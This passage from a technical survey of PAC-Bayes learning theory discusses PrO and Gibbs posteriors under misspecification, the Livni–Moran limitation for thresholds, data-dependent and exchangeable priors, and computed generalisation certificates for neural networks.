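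For a bounded kernel score, the pair argument does not depend on the size of Θ, so the small-ball results still apply. If the truth is a mixture of two curves, and the neighbourhood of each satisfies −log π(B_r) ≤ C·r^(−a), the divergence from the prior is at most the weighted average of the two values of −log π(B_r). The average divergence of the PrO predictor then falls like n^(−1/(2+a)). For a Brownian prior and two curves in its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, this rate is n^(−1/3).

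### What the extra modes mean

McLatchie and colleagues also interpret the spread of the PrO posterior as information about the model. On 5,988 golf putts, they fit the probability of success as a logistic function of distance. The Bayes posterior is concentrated, while the PrO posterior for the effect of distance has two modes, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. The data cannot establish this because each putt has one yes-or-no outcome. A mixture of logistic curves therefore predicts only a success probability at each distance, which is a single curve, so the data cannot distinguish two groups of golfers from one group whose curve is not logistic. The two modes are evidence that the logistic shape is wrong.

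The evidence for the predictive gains is stronger. One experiment used a quadratic regression to predict redshift, which has a long right tail, on data from about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The Bayes intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%, and the PrO posterior had better coverage and a lower cross-validated log loss.

### The case for Gibbs posteriors

Often the aim is to learn θ. In the cube example, θ* is the mean of the data whatever their distribution, and a posterior for the mean should narrow as data accumulate. With two groups at −1 and 1, the Gibbs posterior narrows around the best single value, which is near 0. The PrO posterior describes how to combine models, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the mean. Gibbs posteriors are designed for learning θ, and they remain valid under misspecification for anyone who accepts their objective as the right measure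 of a posterior's quality, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) argues for the Bayes posterior. An analyst who suspects two groups can also include both in the model and use a Gibbs posterior for the pair.

In a well-specified model, no mixture predicts better than the true parameter, so the Gibbs posterior misses no gain from mixing. The guarantee for the PrO posterior allows an extra divergence of order log(n)/√n, whereas Gibbs posteriors can reach rates near 1/n under the conditions of the fast-rate theorems. If the truth in the example is N(0, 1), with n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the averaged Gibbs predictor has divergence below 0.0001. The normal mixing distribution centred at 0 that minimises the expected PrO objective gives a divergence of about 0.003, which is still small but more than thirty times as large.

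The PrO posterior is also wider than the Gibbs posterior. Its standard deviation shrinks like λ^(−1/4) instead of λ^(−1/2), because a spread of standard deviation s around the true θ raises the average risk in proportion to s² but raises the divergence of the mixture only in proportion to s⁴. At λ = 100 the standard deviation is about 0.56, compared with 0.17 for the Gibbs posterior. With λ of order √n, McLatchie and colleagues state a contraction rate of n^(−1/4) in parameter distance for the PrO posterior and point out that the Gibbs posterior has the same rate. In this example the Gibbs posterior does reach that rate, but the spread of the PrO posterior shrinks only like n^(−1/8).

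## Learnable classes where every fixed prior fails

The constant c in the prior-mass condition depends on the data distribution, and the condition doesn't limit how large c can be. This has hardly mattered so far because c enters the rates only through a logarithm. But in some problems, c alone makes the bound useless, even though the model has a single parameter and a simple rule solves the problem with a few dozen examples.

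### A threshold on a line

A threshold classifier f_θ predicts 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. Let θ lie in [0,1], with a uniform prior. Suppose the inputs are uniform on an interval of width w centred at θ*, and f_θ* gives every label without error. A threshold inside the interval is wrong exactly on the inputs between θ and θ*, so its risk is |θ−θ*|/w. A threshold outside the interval has risk 1/2. For r below 1/2, therefore,

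π(B_r) = 2rw.

The prior-mass condition holds with d_π = 1 and c = 1/(2w). Since θ* makes no errors, the Bernstein condition holds with K = 1, and the fast-rate theorem with λ = n/2 bounds the average risk of the randomised predictor by

(4/n)·log(en/(4w)).

At w = 1, about 460 examples bring this bound to 0.05. At w = 10^(−100), log(1/w) adds 230 to the logarithm, and reaching 0.05 takes about 19,200 examples.

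Shrinking the interval does not make the learning problem harder. A threshold with no training errors can have risk above ε only if the sample misses a region of probability ε immediately to the left or right of θ*, which happens with probability at most 2(1−ε)^n. With 1,000 examples, the risk is at most 0.0037 at 95% confidence. This bound holds for every w because the argument uses only the order of the points on the line, which does not depend on w.

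The narrow interval also harms the Gibbs posterior itself. With n = 900, λ = 450 and w = 10^(−100), the thresholds near θ* have a total unnormalised weight of about exp(−236), while the useless thresholds outside the interval have a total of exp(−226) or more. Nearly all of the posterior mass is therefore on the useless thresholds. A larger λ fixes this. As λ tends to infinity, the posterior becomes uniform on the thresholds that make no training errors, and it predicts well.

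The certificate is still poor. The error-free thresholds fill a gap of length about 2w/n, so the posterior's divergence from the prior is about log(n/(2w)). The top row of this table shows the resulting Seeger–Maurer bound for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence.

| Upper bound on the risk | w = 1 | w = 10^(−100) | w = 10^(−1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, uniform prior on [0,1] | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
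| PAC-Bayes, prior from half of the data | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Direct argument, any error-free threshold | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |

Localisation does not help, because Catoni's own dimension rises from 1 at w = 1 to about 230 at w = 10^(−100).

Another fixed prior would have the same difficulty with a different distribution. If [0,1] is divided into 10^100 intervals of equal width, any prior gives at least one of them a mass of 10^(−100) or less. If the inputs are uniform on that interval, every threshold with risk below 1/2 lies inside it. The uniform prior satisfies the prior-mass condition for each w, but no prior satisfies it with the same constant for all distributions.

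### The theorem of Livni and Moran

The interval example has a loophole, because a PAC-Bayes prior may depend on the distribution P that generates the sample, though not on the sample itself. Nobody could compute such a prior in practice, but it could still explain why a learner succeeds. A prior that is uniform on the interval of inputs reduces the divergence at every w to about log(n/2), or 6.2 for 1,000 examples.

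Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that even priors of this kind are not enough. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to N and the hypotheses be the thresholds on them. Take any algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior ρ, and any γ between 0 and 1. Then there is a distribution, with labels that follow one of the thresholds exactly, such that for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, at least one of these holds:

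- KL(ρ||π) is at least of order (γ²/n²)·log(Φ/n), up to logarithmic factors.
- E_ρ[R] > 1/2 − γ − n/Φ.

Here Φ = log^(n)(N)/(10n/γ)^(3n), where log^(n) means the logarithm applied n times. For fixed n and γ, Φ tends to infinity with N. Setting γ = 1/4 gives a corollary for thresholds on the whole numbers. For every algorithm, every n and every number M, there is a distribution such that, under every prior, either the divergence exceeds M or the risk exceeds 1/4 with probability at least 1/16. Yet fewer than 50 examples are enough for any rule that makes no training errors to have risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence.

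No single distribution is hard for every algorithm. If the distribution of inputs is known, a list of about 1/ε thresholds contains one within ε/2 of each possible threshold, and a uniform prior on that list gives a good bound. The hard distribution therefore depends on the algorithm. The posterior that is uniform on the error-free thresholds works for every interval if the prior may depend on P, but it fails when the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, 2^(−N) with equal probability. At least half of the posterior mass then lies between the smallest input labelled 1 in the sample and half that input, so the posterior nearly determines which input it was. That input varies over roughly N/n places from sample to sample, so the typical divergence from any one prior grows like log(N/n).

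Livni and Moran extend this idea to all algorithms. They first use Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, to show that every algorithm behaves predictably on some subset of at least Φ inputs. On that subset, the probability of predicting 1 at a new input depends almost entirely on the sample's labels, the order of its points and the new input's position among them. They then take the hard distribution to be uniform on the subset, with the true threshold in the middle.

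The second step is a sensitivity argument. If the posterior predicts well, its probability of predicting 1 rises from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right. By regularity it can change only at the n sample points, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at one of them. If that point moves between its neighbours while the others stay fixed, the jump moves with it. The posteriors for different positions therefore differ noticeably, and no single prior can be close to all of them. If the point has m possible positions, the posterior's divergence from the prior is at least of order log(m)/(n²·log log m) for at least a quarter of them.

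The theorem also limits which learners can have a PAC-Bayes guarantee. If an algorithm's divergence from a suitable prior stays below a fixed number on every threshold problem, its risk is high on some of them. Livni and Moran contrast such algorithms with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input and learns every threshold problem quickly.

The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review records an objection that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist than the one the paper uses, and the reply that Seeger's bound can fail too. The theorem is about the KL divergence itself, so it applies to any bound that becomes useless as KL/n grows.

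The theorem is a weak restriction in practice, because the sample size it requires of a PAC-Bayes analysis grows only like log* N, the number of times one must take logarithms of N to get down to 1. When the domain is all 64-bit integers, log* N is 4. Livni and Moran leave open whether some learner has a PAC-Bayes bound that becomes small once n is of order log* N. They suggest looking for one among differentially private algorithms, whose output barely depends on any single example, because there is a private learner for thresholds that needs only about (log* N)² examples. The theorem also does not cover priors that depend on the sample.

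### A prior built from half of the data

The simplest such prior uses the first half of the sample to find the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The prior π is uniform on that gap, and the bound is computed on the second half, which is independent of π. If the inputs are uniform on an interval, the thresholds that make no errors on the full sample typically fill about half of the gap, so the divergence is about log 2. With 1,000 examples, the certificate is 0.015 at every w.

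With the half-data prior, however, only 500 examples count in the bound. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, describe this loss as a factor of 2, which a better informed prior often more than offsets. At w = 1, where the fixed prior was already good, the half-data prior is slightly worse.

The objection that Picard-Weibel and colleagues raised to pretrained priors applies here too, since the first 500 examples do most of the learning.

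Some methods avoid a fixed split. Rivasplata and colleagues cite a prior that mixes hypotheses trained on different folds of the sample. They also restate a result of Dziugaite and Roy for differentially private priors, which may use the whole sample. If changing one example changes the prior probability of any set by at most a factor e^ε, the KL term in the bound grows by

nε²/2 + ε·√((n/2)·log(4/δ)) + log 2.

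For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 2.7 at ε = 0.01 and 65 at ε = 0.1.

Private priors do not solve the problem for thresholds, however. Replacing all n examples one by one changes the prior's probabilities by at most a factor e^(nε). The prior computed on a fixed dummy sample is a fixed prior, so the divergence from the private prior is at most nε smaller than the divergence from that fixed prior. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 100. If the divergence from every fixed prior can be arbitrarily large, so can the divergence from a private one.

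### Priors that depend on 2n points

Another kind of prior can depend on all the training inputs, but not on which points are in the training set. Its definition uses a ghost sample of n further examples from the same distribution. The i-th training example and the i-th ghost example form an unordered pair, and the prior may depend on these n pairs in any way. Grünwald and colleagues call such a prior "almost exchangeable", a name they take from Audibert's 2004 thesis, and they trace the idea to that thesis and Catoni's monograph.

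Given the pairs, fair coin flips decide which member of each pair belongs to the training sample, and the prior does not depend on the flips. For a fixed θ, the ghost loss minus the training loss is an average of n terms with independent random signs, each at most 1 in size. Since (e^t + e^(−t))/2 ≤ e^(t²/2), averaging over the flips gives

E[exp(λ·(ghost loss − training loss))] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)).

This replaces Hoeffding's lemma in the derivation of the PAC-Bayes bound, and the remaining steps work as before for each set of pairs. Averaging over the ghost sample turns the ghost loss into the risk. With the best λ, the risk of the randomised predictor exceeds its training loss on average by at most √(2·KL/n), where KL is the average divergence. This is twice the corresponding bound for a fixed prior with the same divergence, √(KL/(2n)).

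For thresholds the divergence becomes small. A learner that puts its threshold at the smallest input labelled 1 chooses one of the 2n paired inputs, or predicts 0 everywhere if it has seen no label 1. A uniform prior on these 2n+1 classifiers gives a divergence of log(2n+1), which is 7.6 for 1,000 examples at every w. Under a continuous prior the divergence would be infinite, because the learner is deterministic.

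The same idea covers any class of finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For thresholds d is 1. By a classical lemma of Sauer and Shelah, such a class labels 2n inputs in at most (2en/d)^d different ways. A uniform prior on one classifier for each labelling gives a divergence of at most

d·log(2en/d),

provided that the learner picks consistently among classifiers that fit the sample equally well. Grünwald and colleagues state the bound as d·log(2n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the two expressions are 86 and 99. They also treat learners whose output depends on only k of the training examples, such as a support vector machine, and get k·log(2n).

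Their main contribution is a fast rate for these priors. Under the Bernstein condition with constant K ≥ 1, the average gap between risk and training loss for empirical risk minimisation is at most about 29K·KL/n. For noiseless thresholds with 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.029, compared with 0.045 from the square-root form. The fast rate still holds under label noise that flips each label with a fixed probability below 1/2, where standard bounds would decrease only like √(KL/n). This rate is for the average over samples. A bound that holds with high probability retains a term of order 1/√n, because even the training loss of a single fixed hypothesis fluctuates that much, but this term does not grow with the divergence.

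The term d·log(2en/d) depends on the richness of the whole class, including hypotheses that the learner would never choose. Seldin compares this to a buffet's fixed entry charge, and PAC-Bayes was meant to avoid it. For a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds n, the bound is useless. A Gibbs posterior built from such a prior also needs the ghost inputs, although unlabelled data can supply them.

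### Divergences that tolerate a bad prior

One can also keep the badly placed prior and change the penalty for moving away from it. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, study the distribution ρ that minimises

E_ρ[R_n] + D(ρ, π)/λ,

where the divergence D never exceeds some number M. Examples are the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to the same set, and the squared Hellinger distance. Both are at most 1, even when ρ and π have no mass in common.

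A point mass on the hypothesis with the lowest training loss now costs at most M/λ, so the minimiser satisfies

E_ρ[R_n] ≤ (lowest training loss) + M/λ

for every prior. With λ proportional to n, Mildner and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on hypotheses with excess risk at most ε_n, for any ε_n that tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. The prior can be anything at all. It may even give no mass to the best hypotheses.

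With a total variation penalty, moving a unit of prior mass to the best-fitting hypothesis lowers the average training loss by the difference between the two hypotheses' losses and raises the penalty by 1/λ. So the optimal posterior keeps the prior mass wherever the training loss is within 1/λ of the minimum and moves the rest to the best-fitting hypothesis. In the threshold example with w = 10^(−100), it moves practically all the mass. The result is empirical risk minimisation, which works well for thresholds.

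The guarantee therefore depends on a condition on the loss. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, every hypothesis with excess risk above ε_n must have a training loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times ε_n. Thresholds meet this condition because the class is simple. A class that can memorise any labels fails it, since it contains hypotheses with zero training error and a risk of 1/2. PAC-Bayes bounds allow such hypotheses if their prior mass is small, whereas a bounded penalty cannot keep the posterior away from them.

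The paper's example of locating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape shows how easily the condition fails. Diaconis and Freedman constructed cases in which the Bayes posterior for the centre oscillates between two wrong values, and Mildner and colleagues argue that any bounded divergence fixes this. However, their hypotheses include every symmetric error distribution, and a density with narrow spikes at the data points can have arbitrarily high likelihood whatever the centre, so the training loss has no lower bound. They miss this because they treat the negative log density as nonnegative in their proof. The example needs a smaller set of error distributions.

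### Certificates for neural networks

Computed bounds for neural networks rely heavily on data-dependent priors. Recent bounds are much tighter than those of Dziugaite and Roy (2017). According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), the strongest bounds still come mostly from PAC-Bayes and from compressing the network.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) report tight PAC-Bayes bounds in *Bound to Disagree*. They train an ordinary network on part of the data, centre a Gaussian prior on its weights, and train the means and variances of a Gaussian posterior on the rest. At 99% confidence, their bound on the error of the randomised network is 2.28% on MNIST, where its test error is 0.82%, and 14.04% on CIFAR-10, where its test error is 11.33%.

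The posterior hardly moves from the prior, with divergences of only 4.68 on MNIST and 1.62 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the first stage used 60% or 70% of the training data, which leaves roughly 12,000 images for the bound. The term log(2√n/δ) is about 10, several times the divergence. Setting the divergence to zero would lower the certificate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the certificate is close to an ordinary held-out test of the pretrained network.

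Results with fixed priors show how much the pretraining contributes. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, quote the certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed on MNIST with a data-independent prior. The best one for a convolutional network is 21.7%, nearly ten times the 2.28% above. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differ, but the prior explains most of the gap. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* puts its prior on data distributions instead of weights. Its MNIST certificates stay at or below 10.3% for networks with between 7,850 and 4.2 million parameters, while classical bounds on the weights become useless at about 100,000 parameters and above.

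| Result | Dataset | Prior | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, convolutional network | MNIST | Fixed | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization*, deep convolutional networks | MNIST | Dirichlet process | 0.8–1.0% | 8.8–9.4% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, convolutional network | MNIST | Trained on 20% of the data | 0.82% | 2.28% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Trained on 60–70% of the data | 11.33% | 14.04% |

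The PAC-Bayes certificates of Bazinet and colleagues apply to the randomised networks. The paper's main contribution is a way to transfer a guarantee to the single network that was trained, which is what most people want. The risk of a network f is at most the risk of another predictor h plus the probability that f and h disagree, and unlabelled data are enough to bound that probability. For ordinary networks with test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10, transferring the PAC-Bayes certificates gives bounds of 4.83% and 28.13%. Training h on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest gives much tighter bounds, 1.79% and 17.36%, without a PAC-Bayes argument.

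### The divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues keep the prior fixed and ask whether a PAC-Bayes bound can tell learning from memorising when the training error is close to zero. They start from an exact formula for the Gibbs posterior's divergence. The derivative of −log Z_λ with respect to λ is the average training loss E_{ρ_λ}[R_n], so

KL(ρ_λ||π) = ∫ from 0 to λ of ( E_{ρ_γ}[R_n] − E_{ρ_λ}[R_n] ) dγ.

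The average training loss under the Gibbs posterior never rises as the learning rate increases. At learning rate λ, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is the area between this loss curve and its level at λ. If a hypothesis drawn at λ has zero training error and the whole area under the curve up to λ is A, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most 2(A + log(2√n/δ))/n.

In the threshold example with w = 10^(−100), the curve stays at about 1/2 until λ reaches about 470 and then drops towards zero. The area under it is about 235, which agrees with the divergence, log(n/(2w)).

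A large network can reach a training error near zero on both true and random labels, so the end of the curve does not distinguish them. But the curve should fall much earlier for true labels, because many more hypotheses fit them moderately well. This makes the area under the curve smaller, which lowers the bound.

To test this, Maurer and colleagues split MNIST into the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles. In one experiment they trained a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units on 8,000 examples, under a Gaussian prior on the weights. They approximated the Gibbs posterior at learning rates up to 64,000 (8n) using Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. They then repeated everything with random labels.

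With random labels, the training error fell to about 0.1 or less at the largest learning rate. The true error is 1/2, and the bound stayed above it. With true labels, the training error on MNIST had already dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 at λ = 500, and the bound stayed slightly above the test error. On CIFAR-10, the training error dropped more slowly and there was more overfitting.

These bounds are not guarantees, because the formula requires exact Gibbs posteriors. By Maurer and colleagues' error estimates, rigorously correcting for approximate ones would require gradient steps of about 10^(−7), which is impractical. They instead look for the smallest factor that, applied to the area for random labels, still gives a bound of at least 1/2, and multiply the area for true labels by the same factor. This assumes that the approximation distorts both areas in the same proportion. They sketch an argument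 for this only in linear regression.

The calibration therefore guarantees that the random-label test succeeds. But the calibration factors were 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, both below 1, so the uncalibrated areas already gave random labels a bound above 1/2. The calibration lowers the bound for true labels, which remained above the test error in every case tested.

On all ten MNIST classes, the calibrated bound is 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%. The best fixed-prior bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the same architecture is 31.6%, for a network with a test error of 9.2%. For a convolutional network, the calibrated bound is 20.3% and the test error is 1.8%, compared with 21.7% and 5.1% for theirs. Unlike the calibrated bounds, those from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues are rigorous.
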